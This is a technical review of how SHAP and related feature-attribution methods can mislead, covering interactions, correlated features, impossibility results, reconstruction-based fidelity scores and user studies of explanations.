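A SHAP value of zero can also mislead. In the model f = x1 − 2·x1·x2, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 − x1·x2, which is zero for every x1 when x2 is 1. But the output there is −x1, so it falls by one unit for each unit increase in x1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a cancer-trial study that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which the values alone don't establish.

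Even specialists describe SHAP values this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents one common version as the change in the prediction if the feature were set to its baseline value. When x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, setting x1 to its average of zero lowers the prediction by 0.1, but the SHAP value of x1 is 0.3. The description is accurate only for a feature without interactions.

### An unused feature with a rising line

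Correlation between features causes a different problem. Suppose the model is f = x1, and x1 and x2 follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9. The model ignores x2, but x2 may still get a nonzero SHAP value, depending on how the software fills in x1 when only x2 is known. The software can draw x1 from all the data, independently of x2, or only from cases with the same x2.

| Known features | Average output, independent | Average output, conditional |
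|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9·x2 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 | x1 |

With independent filling-in, x2 never changes the average, so its SHAP value is zero. With conditional filling-in, x2 adds 0.9·x2 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.45·x2, which leaves x1 − 0.45·x2 for x1.

Both conditional plots would mislead a reader about the model. The dots for x2 form a thin rising line that is very easy to read, but the model never uses x2. The dots for x1 scatter around a line of slope 0.595 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, which wrongly suggests that x1 interacts with another feature.

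Filling in features independently avoids this but runs the model on unrealistic inputs. When x1 is 2, real values of x2 average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, but independently drawn values average zero, about four standard deviations lower.

That does no harm if the model is just f = x1. But suppose the model also adds 5 whenever x1 exceeds x2 by more than 2, which happens in about one real case in 260,000. For a case with both features at 2, the prediction is still 2. But when the software keeps x1 at 2 and draws x2 independently, half the rows trigger the extra 5. The SHAP values become 3.25 for x1 and −1.25 for x2, instead of 2 and 0. The conditional values stay close to 1.1 and 0.9.

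### The dispute over filling in

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for filling in inputs independently. A program's inputs cause its output, and changing one input doesn't change the others, however strongly the features are correlated in the world. To find the effect of fixing some inputs, one should therefore draw the rest from their usual distribution, regardless of the fixed values. This doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in the world.

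Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used independent ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues considered the approximation the correct definition, and wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" it. They also explained why x2, which the model doesn't use, gets credit even though the Shapley rule gives zero to a player who adds nothing. The rule applies to the game between coalitions, and x2 does add something in the conditional game because knowing x2 changes the expected output.

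The opposing argument is that a model's behavior on impossible inputs shouldn't affect its explanation. In a census data example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), filling in features independently can combine "never married" with "husband". Rows spliced together this way usually lie far from the real data (*Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, 2020), where models are often unstable (*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, 2022).

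The harm from spliced rows may depend on the type of model. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that trees are safer because their outputs stay within the values they learned at their end points, while smooth models such as neural networks can extrapolate to extreme values. They offered this as an explanation for distorted partial dependence curves, which use the same kind of spliced rows, but didn't test it directly.

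Conditional filling-in requires the analyst to estimate how the features depend on one another, which is hard when there are many of them. *Threading the Needle* shows that someone can manipulate even exact conditional values by changing how the model behaves away from the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both ways of filling in features raise serious issues.

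*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice depends on the purpose, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, loan applicants lowered their predicted risk of default by setting features to the average in order of SHAP value. Using the independent values led to much larger reductions. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in log-odds, and in such a model a feature's independent SHAP value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average.

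The second experiment used real gene activity measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values, which spread credit among correlated genes, ranked more of the 40 near the top. This favours conditional values for finding causes in the data, though not for describing the model. Training a model that itself spreads weight among correlated genes had a similar benefit.

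Credit for an unused feature can even be useful. If a lender's model uses a person's neighbourhood but not their race, conditional values may give race some credit, revealing that neighbourhood acts as a proxy for it. A plain correlation analysis could also reveal this, as the same paper notes.

Other proposals use knowledge of the world outside the model. With the method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), x2 in the example would get 0.45·x2 if it causes x1, and zero if x1 causes it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* considers only orders in which causes enter before their effects, so x2 would get 0.9·x2 if it causes x1. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) instead still sets inputs but restricts the calculation to realistic rows.

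Independent filling-in is the better starting point for judging how well a plot matches the model, because it never gives credit to a feature the model ignores. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends it for explaining a model, and recommends the conditional version for exploring data. An analyst with strongly correlated features should still check how many of the filled-in rows could be real.

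### The library's default

The SHAP library's tree estimator has defaulted to the "auto" setting since version 0.47 (March 2025). According to SHAP's reference page, the estimator then uses independent filling-in if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it uses the tree-path method, which relies on the training-row counts stored with the tree. SHAP's *Release notes* list no further change to this default through version 0.52.0 (May 2026).

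Two analysts can therefore get different plots of the same model if only one of them supplies background data. The tree-path method can also give different values for two trees that make the same predictions but are built differently. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are equal in 90% of cases, and a tree outputs x1. For a case where both are 1, the values are as follows.

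| Tree | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Splits only on x1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Splits on x2 first, then on x1 in both branches | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the second tree, a known x2 leads to a branch where 90% of the training rows have x1 = 1, so x2 gets credit, as it would with conditional filling-in. A random forest can easily contain such a tree because it considers only some of the features at each split.

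*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) identified this dependence on the tree's structure. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructed two trees with identical predictions but opposite signs for the same feature's SHAP value. Selbæk and Hammer found almost no difference on average between the two methods on real datasets, so differences this large may be rare in practice. Supplying background data avoids the problem.

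### Many effects in one number

A model with 20 features can have 20 separate effects, 190 pair effects and 1,140 triple effects. Larger groups bring the total to over a million possible effects, but a SHAP chart shows 20 numbers for each prediction.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out exactly when SHAP values are enough to recover a model's shape plots. Each way of filling in missing features corresponds to one way of writing the model as a sum of terms that involve one feature, two features or more. An additive model has only single-feature terms, so SHAP has no shared terms to split between features, and its values recover the shape plots.

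The result holds only when missing features are filled in independently of the known ones, or conditionally on them if the features really are independent. In the example f = x1, the model is additive but the features are correlated, so conditional values don't recover it. Bordt and von Luxburg also tested the kernel estimator on a trained additive model, and the dots lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

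When features interact, different models can have the same SHAP values for a case, so the values alone do not show whether a prediction came from the features' separate effects or from a complicated combination of them. Positive and negative interactions may also cancel out, leaving a heavily used feature with a value of zero.

Reporting more numbers solves this in principle. Bordt and von Luxburg defined a series of explanations that starts with ordinary SHAP values and adds separate values for pairs, triples and larger groups of features. For an income model with ten features, the scattered dots for age approached a single curve as larger groups were included. But the method tries every combination of features, and interactions among many features are hard to estimate. In a test function with a three-way interaction, enough samples gave precise estimates. A seven-way interaction could be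 detected, but estimating it precisely would have needed far too many samples.

### Guessing direction from a single attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a single attribution can reveal little about how a model behaves near an input. For example, if a model has one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, the feature's SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output. For f(x) = x, the average is zero, so the SHAP value at x = 0.1 is 0.1.

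A second model outputs −x when x is at least −0.5, and 2.2·x + 1.6 below that. Its average is −0.2 and its output at 0.1 is −0.1, so the SHAP value is again 0.1, even though this model falls at x = 0.1 where the first one rises. The bend below −0.5 changes the average, and therefore the attribution, without changing the model's output near 0.1.

The theorem covers any method whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline and which, in an additive model, computes each feature's attribution from that feature's function alone. SHAP meets both conditions. The theorem also requires that the family of possible models be flexible enough to bend in regions away from the input, and that some of the background data lie in those regions. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not.

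Suppose a user has a rule that uses a feature's attribution to tell rising models from falling ones. The rule has a worst-case success rate for each kind of model. The theorem shows that these two rates add up to at most 1, the same total a coin toss achieves.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which ordinary training may not produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. In almost all the tests, SHAP did about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Their version of LIME used copies close to the input, so its result does not apply to the LIME library's wide default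 neighbourhood.

The theorem is also less of a problem for scatter plots than for bar charts, because it assumes that the user sees attributions for only one input. In the one-feature example, a scatter plot would show the whole bent function, including its fall around 0.1. Interactions remove this advantage. In the model f = x1 + 1.5·x1·x2, the dots at x2 = −0.8 rise as x1 increases while the output falls, no matter how many cases the plot contains.

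*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes a type of neural network with built-in explanations, proves a related result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It contrasts these with the complex functions of the earlier theorem, but the contrast seems overstated, since the bent model above has only two straight pieces. The more useful difference is that *Sum-of-Parts* offers a remedy by giving attributions to groups of features.

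Treating several words as one feature can help with text. Suppose a network scores a sentence at 0 with neither "not" nor "bad", 0 with only "not", −1 with only "bad" and 0.5 with both. The Shapley rule gives 0.75 to "not" and −0.25 to "bad". A single value of 0.5 for "not bad" is easier to interpret, but someone has to find the right group first.

### Credit for features that could not matter

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to criticise SHAP. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Their examples have yes-or-no features, with every combination of values equally likely.

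One of their examples can be restated as an invented lending rule. If an applicant has a guarantor, the lender approves the loan when income is high. Without a guarantor, the lender approves it when the applicant has savings. Under this rule, the lender refuses an applicant who has a guarantor and savings but a low income. Savings are irrelevant here because the lender refuses anyone with a guarantor and a low income. Yet the SHAP value for savings is +1/8, compared with −1/4 for the guarantor and −3/8 for income.

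Savings get credit because some coalitions leave out the guarantor, and when it is unknown whether there is one, savings raise the average chance of approval. In this case the irrelevant feature at least has the smallest value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a worse example, shown here with one choice of numbers.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
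|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, and changing x2 has no effect. But x1 has a SHAP value of 0 and x2 has a SHAP value of 1. Adding x1 first raises the average output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 2 to 1, so its two contributions cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues answer the possible objection that such examples are artificial by arguing that there are arbitrarily many of them, including smooth models that output amounts. They still assume that features are independent and evenly distributed, and having many examples doesn't show how often trained models behave this way.

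The SHAP values can also be fairly defended as measuring how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output. For someone who doesn't know x1, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 2. But this doesn't help a reader who wants to know which features to change, because the chart would lead them to pick x2.

The critics have changed their view of what causes the problem. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the usual way of assigning values to coalitions and proposes a different one.

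A simple alternative gives a coalition the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the lending example, the guarantor and income would get 1/2 each and savings nothing. In the table, x1 would get all the credit. But these values always add up to 1, not to the prediction minus the baseline, and they don't show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that a fast general algorithm for values that respect relevance is unlikely.

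### Interaction plots

Plotting interactions separately can repair the what-if reading. For tree models, SHAP's software can return the interaction values for each case as a small table. For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8 in the model f = x1 + x1·x2, the table would be:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| x2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The diagonal holds each feature's own effect, and each −0.2 entry off the diagonal is half of the pair's effect. Each row adds up to the feature's SHAP value, which is 0.3 for x1 and −0.2 for x2. To find the effect of moving x1 away from zero while x2 stays fixed, the reader adds x1's own effect to the *whole* pair effect, which gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, the same as in the model.

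This works if features interact only in pairs and the software fills in absent features independently. When larger groups interact, the pair values also include shares of those interactions. A model with 20 features also has 190 possible pair plots. By default, the shapiq library plots the interaction with the largest average size, which is a sensible place to start but may miss an effect confined to a few cases.

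### Separate plots for subgroups

Splitting the cases into groups, which narrows the cloud of dots, can also correct the what-if reading, but only if the analyst recomputes the SHAP values with background rows from the same group. Hiding the other dots does not change the slopes of those that remain. In the small model, the dots with x2 between −1 and −0.6 have slopes between 0.5 and 0.7 either way, while the true slopes run from 0 to 0.4.

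In this group, x2 averages −0.8, so the average output when only x1 is known becomes 0.2·x1. The new SHAP value of x1 is 0.1·x1 + 0.5·x1·(1 + x2).

| x2 | True slope | SHAP slope, all rows as background | SHAP slope, group as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The recomputed slopes are never off by more than 0.1. Combinations of rows from the same group may also be more realistic if the group is based on a correlated feature. But each group has fewer rows, and its SHAP values are measured from the group's own average, so readers can't compare heights between plots without allowing for the different baselines.

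A question about one case is simpler to answer by running the model again with the feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated runs once the user has a precise question. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features in combination took roughly 20,000 runs, but measuring the effect of one specific change takes only two. The result describes the model, and the user still has to decide whether the changed input is realistic. For example, raising a patient's weight in a health model without changing waist size may describe a patient who could not exist.

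## Measuring how much of the model a picture conveys

People usually look at plots to learn how a model treats cases in general, which running the model again on one case doesn't show. If a set of plots describes the model well, someone who has only the plots should be able to predict the model's output for a new case. A program can run this test without human readers to measure the fidelity of the whole set.

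### Adding up the curves

The program needs one curve per feature, such as a partial dependence curve or the average curve through the dots of a SHAP scatter plot. It then takes three steps:

1. Take a case that played no part in drawing the curves, and read the height of each curve at that case's feature value.
2. Add the heights to the baseline to get a rebuilt prediction.
3. Do this for many cases and compare the rebuilt predictions with the model's outputs.

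The score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between rebuilt and actual outputs) / (variance of the actual outputs)

A score of 1 means the curves reproduce the model exactly. A score of 0 means they do no better than always guessing the model's average output, and a negative score means they do worse. LIME's own R² instead compares one local surrogate with the model on altered copies of a single input.

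In the small model f = x1 + x1·x2, the baseline is zero, the average curve for x1 has a slope of 1 and the one for x2 is flat, so the rebuilt prediction is just x1. When x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, the curves give 0.5 and the model gives 0.1. Over all cases, x1 has a variance of 1/3 and the interaction x1·x2 has a variance of 1/9. The two are uncorrelated, so the output has a variance of 4/9. The error is exactly the interaction, which gives

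R² = 1 − (1/9) / (4/9) = 0.75

The curves convey 75% of the variance in the model's output, and the remaining 25% comes from interaction. Partial dependence, SHAP, and LIME with copies centred on the input all produce the same two curves here, so all three score 75%. The model f = x1 + 1.5·x1·x2 has the same two curves but scores only 57%, so a reader needs the score to know how far to rely on the curves.

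The score also measures how much is lost when a SHAP plot is smoothed into its average curve, which in the small model is a quarter of the variance. However, the program averages the dots before reading them, so the full bow-tie also scores 75%, even if a careful reader could do better by using its colours.

The test would be worthless without the averaging. A case's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the baseline, so using each case's own dots would give a perfect score even if the credit were divided up arbitrarily. Selbæk and Hammer warn against a less obvious version of this mistake, which is to predict a new case by blending the SHAP totals of nearby cases. The individual values cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on how SHAP divided the credit.

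### Two forerunners from 2019

Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, proposed the same kind of ratio for partial dependence plots, but scored one plot at a time instead of adding the curves. For a random forest that predicted Boston house prices, the best single curve, for the share of lower-status residents in the area, scored 0.512. The curve for the number of rooms scored 0.410, and a two-dimensional plot of both features scored 0.759. A partial dependence function of six features scored above 0.93, but it has too many dimensions to plot. Szepannek knew of no research on how well people combine several plots in their heads, and left open what score would be high enough.

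*VINE* (Britton, 2019) presents a tool that groups cases in which a feature has a similar effect and draws one curve per group, labelled, for example, "weekends and holidays". To compare the tool with older plots, Britton had a program read each feature's curve and add the readings to an average. How closely the result agrees with the model is the plot's "information ceiling", since a person reading the same curves by eye is unlikely to do better. VINE's curves had a higher ceiling than partial dependence curves on all three datasets tested.

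On two of the datasets, the separate curves for single cases were hardly better than the partial dependence curve, even though the program used each case's own curve. Britton suspected that unrealistic combinations of feature values were the cause. Double counting may also have contributed. In the small model, a case's curve for x1 contains the whole interaction, and so does its curve for x2. If each curve is centred on its own average, the sum is x1 + 2·x1·x2. This is as far from the model as x1 alone, so the score is again 75%. SHAP values avoid double counting because each feature gets only half of the interaction.

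### Four methods on 13 real datasets

In 2026, Selbæk and Hammer used the rebuilding test in a much larger comparison. They used 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 rows and nine synthetic designs in which they controlled the correlations and interactions. On each, they trained four kinds of model: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated everything on 20 random splits of the data, computing the explanations from three quarters of the rows and testing them on the rest.

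Two of the four explanation methods, partial dependence and accumulated local effects, produce curves directly. Accumulated local effects divides a feature's range into narrow intervals, measures the average change in the model's output when the cases in each interval move from one edge to the other, and adds up these averages. Because each case moves only a short distance, the method largely avoids unrealistic inputs.

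SHAP and LIME give separate numbers for each case. Selbæk and Hammer turned LIME's slopes into contributions, sorted the cases into 20 intervals, each holding about the same number of cases, and joined the intervals' average attributions with straight lines. They did the same with the SHAP values, so the SHAP curve shows the average of the points in a SHAP scatter plot.

The table shows the average agreement with the model (R²) on the real datasets. For the right-hand column, a regression first multiplied each curve by the constant that gave the best fit on the training rows.

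| Method | Curves added as they are | Curves rescaled first |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. The difference between partial dependence and accumulated local effects was too small to show which is better. LIME gained the most from rescaling because its contributions are too small.

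LIME's local surrogates can also predict a new case without being averaged into curves, by blending the predictions of nearby surrogates. This could in principle capture interactions, since the surrogates' slopes differ from place to place, but it scored only 0.463.

### Independent and correlated features

When features are independent, no set of one-feature curves can score higher than partial dependence. In the small model, the interaction x1·x2 averages to zero at any fixed value of x1, because x2 is positive as often as negative, and likewise at any fixed value of x2. The interaction is therefore uncorrelated with any curve for x1 or x2, so changing the partial dependence curves can't recover any of it and can only add error. Selbæk and Hammer use this property to prove the result for any number of independent features.

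The ceiling helps to interpret a low score. If a model's curves score 0.75 and the ceiling is also 0.75, no other set of separate curves could do better, and only a plot of several features together could add more. If the ceiling is 0.95, the curves themselves are poor.

The experiments agreed with the proof. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence every time, by 0.005 on average. In these designs, SHAP's average curves estimate the same quantity as partial dependence, with some extra noise. Rescaling the partial dependence curves brought almost no improvement either, and it slightly lowered the scores for random forests.

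The proof doesn't apply when features are correlated, as real features usually are. Suppose a model outputs x1·x2, and the two features follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9. Partial dependence at x1 = 2 is the average output after setting x1 to 2 in every row and leaving x2 unchanged. Since x2 averages zero, so does the output. The same is true at every other value and for x2, so both partial dependence curves are flat and the score is 0. In the original rows, however, x2 is usually close to x1, so the output is close to x1 squared. The SHAP scatter plot is made from those rows, and the average curve through its dots is U-shaped, with the formula 0.45·(x1² − 1). Adding the matching curve for x2 gives a score of 0.98.

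That high score is misleading for someone who wants to know what would happen if x1 changed. For a case with both features at 1, lowering x1 to −1 changes the output from 1 to −1, yet the SHAP curve has the same height at both values of x1. The rebuilding test measures how well the curves predict the output for cases like those in the data, not how well they predict the effect of changing a feature.

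Scores can also exceed the ceiling when features are correlated. On the real datasets, 48% of the results for methods other than partial dependence were above it. Selbæk and Hammer suggest using the gain from rescaling as a warning sign of correlation. In the synthetic designs, the gain for partial dependence was 1% to 2% of the score at a correlation of 0.3, but 4% to 59% at 0.85, depending on the kind of model. They conclude that adding the curves without rescaling lowers the score by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real data. Their results on real data don't support this, since rescaling raised the partial dependence score from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%.

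### A control with no explanation in it

SHAP's lead might have come from the averaging in intervals instead of the SHAP values. To check, Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases into the same 20 intervals and averaged the model's predictions in each, without using any explanation method. This gives, for example, the average prediction for people aged 30 to 35. Drawing these curves requires only a table of predictions. Because correlated features share much of their signal, adding the curves directly would count it several times, so the comparison uses rescaled curves for every method.

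The control scored 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP, 0.806 for accumulated local effects and 0.805 for partial dependence. Averaging alone therefore does not explain SHAP's lead. But the explanations add little on this measure, because simple averages of the predictions score nearly as high.

The control scored higher than LIME, whose rescaled curves reached 0.762, although the paper's introduction says that the control loses to every explanation method. Accumulated local effects scored higher than the control, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

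### Predicting the real outcome

Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt predictions with the actual outcomes by measuring the chance that a random positive case received a higher prediction than a random negative one.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| The complex models | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
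| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

They take this as support for keeping an accurate complex model and explaining it afterwards, but the figures are at least as good a reason to use the additive model instead. Switching to it lowers accuracy by 0.017, and its shape plots are exact, while the SHAP curves for the complex model leave out a fifth of the variance in its output.

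The table also shows that matching a model's outputs is different from predicting real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a simple surrogate can match a neural network's outputs closely and still miss what makes the network more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, such a surrogate predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

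### Damaging explanations on purpose

A score meant to measure the quality of explanations should rate a good explanation above a damaged copy of it. Selbæk and Hammer tested six scores this way. They added random noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of half, one or two times the curve's own. In a separate version, they shuffled each curve's heights among the feature values, so the effects kept their sizes but appeared in the wrong places.

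Shuffling the curves sharply lowered the rebuilding score, from 0.798 to −0.416 for SHAP and from 0.702 to −0.654 for partial dependence. The shuffled curves were therefore worse than no curves.

The other five scores are faithfulness correlation, infidelity, max-sensitivity, and the entropy and Gini index of the attributions. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the output changes most for the groups with the largest total attribution. Infidelity shifts the input slightly at random and compares the actual change in output with the change the attributions imply. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly, and lower is better.

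The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each score rated the intact explanation above the damaged one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Noise × 0.5 | Noise × 1 | Noise × 2 | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| Rebuilding (R²) | 93.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
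| Infidelity | 75.7 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 34.7 | 73.8 |
| Gini index | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| Entropy | 34.1 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 28.3 | 32.4 |

The rebuilding score and faithfulness correlation did about equally well, with no significant difference between them. Infidelity handled noise but gave the shuffled curves the better score about two-thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer explain that infidelity depends largely on the sizes of the attributions, which shuffling preserves.

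The damaged version scored better on entropy and the Gini index about two times in three. Noise tends to inflate the attribution of whichever feature it affects, so the list looks more concentrated and therefore simpler. Both are reasonable measures of how short a list feels, but a developer who used them to choose between explanations would often pick the wrong one.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Max-sensitivity does well here because noise and shuffling make curves jagged, so a small change in the input causes a large change in the explanation. The metric doesn't compare the explanation with the model, and an explanation of all zeros would get a perfect score. Counting the kinks in the curves would probably also do well against noise. A fairer set of damaged explanations would include some that are too smooth, such as curves flattened towards zero.

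### Limits of the rebuilding score

The program only adds up one-feature curves, so the score doesn't reflect anything a plot shows about interactions. For the small model, a plot of x1 and x2 together would raise the score from 75% to 100%. Selbæk and Hammer left such plots out because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Choosing which pairs to keep would also mean fitting something to the data, and they wanted a score that depends only on the explanation.

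A high score also doesn't show that the right features got the credit. The earlier example model outputs x1 and ignores x2, yet the sum of its conditional SHAP curves scores 0.96 even though the curves attribute nearly half of the apparent effect to x2.

Selbæk and Hammer always used 20 intervals for SHAP and LIME and acknowledge that they should have tried other numbers. The number of intervals can greatly affect the score. For the earlier feature whose SHAP values follow a regular wave, using 20 intervals averages every wave to zero, so the rebuilt curve is flat and the score is 0, even though the model has no interactions.

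They also left out one real dataset, on which the partial dependence curves for a support vector machine did so badly that this one result dominated the averages. Leaving it out makes partial dependence look better, and they admit that it removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. They could have kept the dataset by reporting a median or separate results for each model.

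All the data were tabular, and no people took part. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation could score well and still be useless to a reader if it spread its information over 40 features.

### People predicting the model

Researchers have also run the test with people in place of the program. In a forward simulation test, participants study an explanation and then predict the model's output. To isolate the effect of the explanation, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants guess the model's output for the same new cases twice. They guessed first after seeing 16 examples with the model's predictions, and again after seeing those examples with explanations added. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

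A second test showed participants an input with its prediction and asked what the model would predict after a change to the input. The 32 participants, students with some training in computer science or statistics, gave over 2,100 answers on film reviews and a table of census data. Before seeing any explanations, they answered about 63% of questions correctly for the reviews and 71% for the census data.

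LIME raised people's accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20 points, and on the reviews by one point. None of the other four kinds of explanation clearly helped on either dataset when Hase and Bansal combined the two tests. They made ten such comparisons, and if no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result as strong as LIME's on the tabular data. People's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly.

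LIME did best here but came last in the rebuilding comparison, which may be because this experiment didn't include SHAP and participants only had to choose between two classes. Bars that are all too short by the same factor can still point to the right class, but they score worse in the rebuilding test because of their size. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* tested both methods and found that people with LIME output answered more of the prediction questions correctly than people with SHAP output, who struggled to tell which feature values raised the probability of a class.

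People seem to add up bars, much as the program adds up curves. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from SHAP or LIME bars. With signed bars, all of them compared the total on one side with the total on the other, often looking only at the longest bars. In a later experiment with 335 people, this strategy fitted the answers best whenever signed bars were on the screen.

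Adding up the bars on the screen is easier than predicting a new case, because a case's SHAP values already contain the answer. The more informative result in *CoAX* is that people who had practised with bars still predicted better after the bars were removed than people who had never seen any. Adding up the bars also takes effort. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that short explanations worked best under time pressure, while longer and more faithful ones worked equally well without it.

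Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied fidelity directly. They showed 200 people line charts in which a peak or a dip in one short stretch decided the class. Shading marked the stretch that supposedly mattered and overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the class of 20 new charts.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions |
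|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations had lost nearly all their value by 70% overlap. The experiment couldn't determine whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real. Overlap and R² are different measures, so these figures don't show whether the gap between SHAP's 0.798 and partial dependence's 0.702 would matter to a reader.

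Even with perfect shading (100% overlap), only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, and many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe what decided the class. At 55% overlap, where predictions were close to guesses, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Readers can lose as much information from an explanation as the explanation loses from the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared rules with weights, using test cases chosen so that the explanation agreed with the model 90% of the time. Someone who followed the explanation perfectly would have scored 90%, but the reported averages for explanations of a single type ranged from about 64% to 79%. People did worse when they had to change one feature to alter the model's prediction. For wine quality, they succeeded 44%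 of the time with weights and 27% with rules.

Even an exact explanation can hinder the people who see it. In one of the apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, some people saw all eight weights of a linear model, an explanation that would score a perfect 1 in the rebuilding test. In a later analysis of the results, these people predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw no weights. They were also less likely to correct the model's prices for unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. That difference almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out what was unusual, which suggests that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment.
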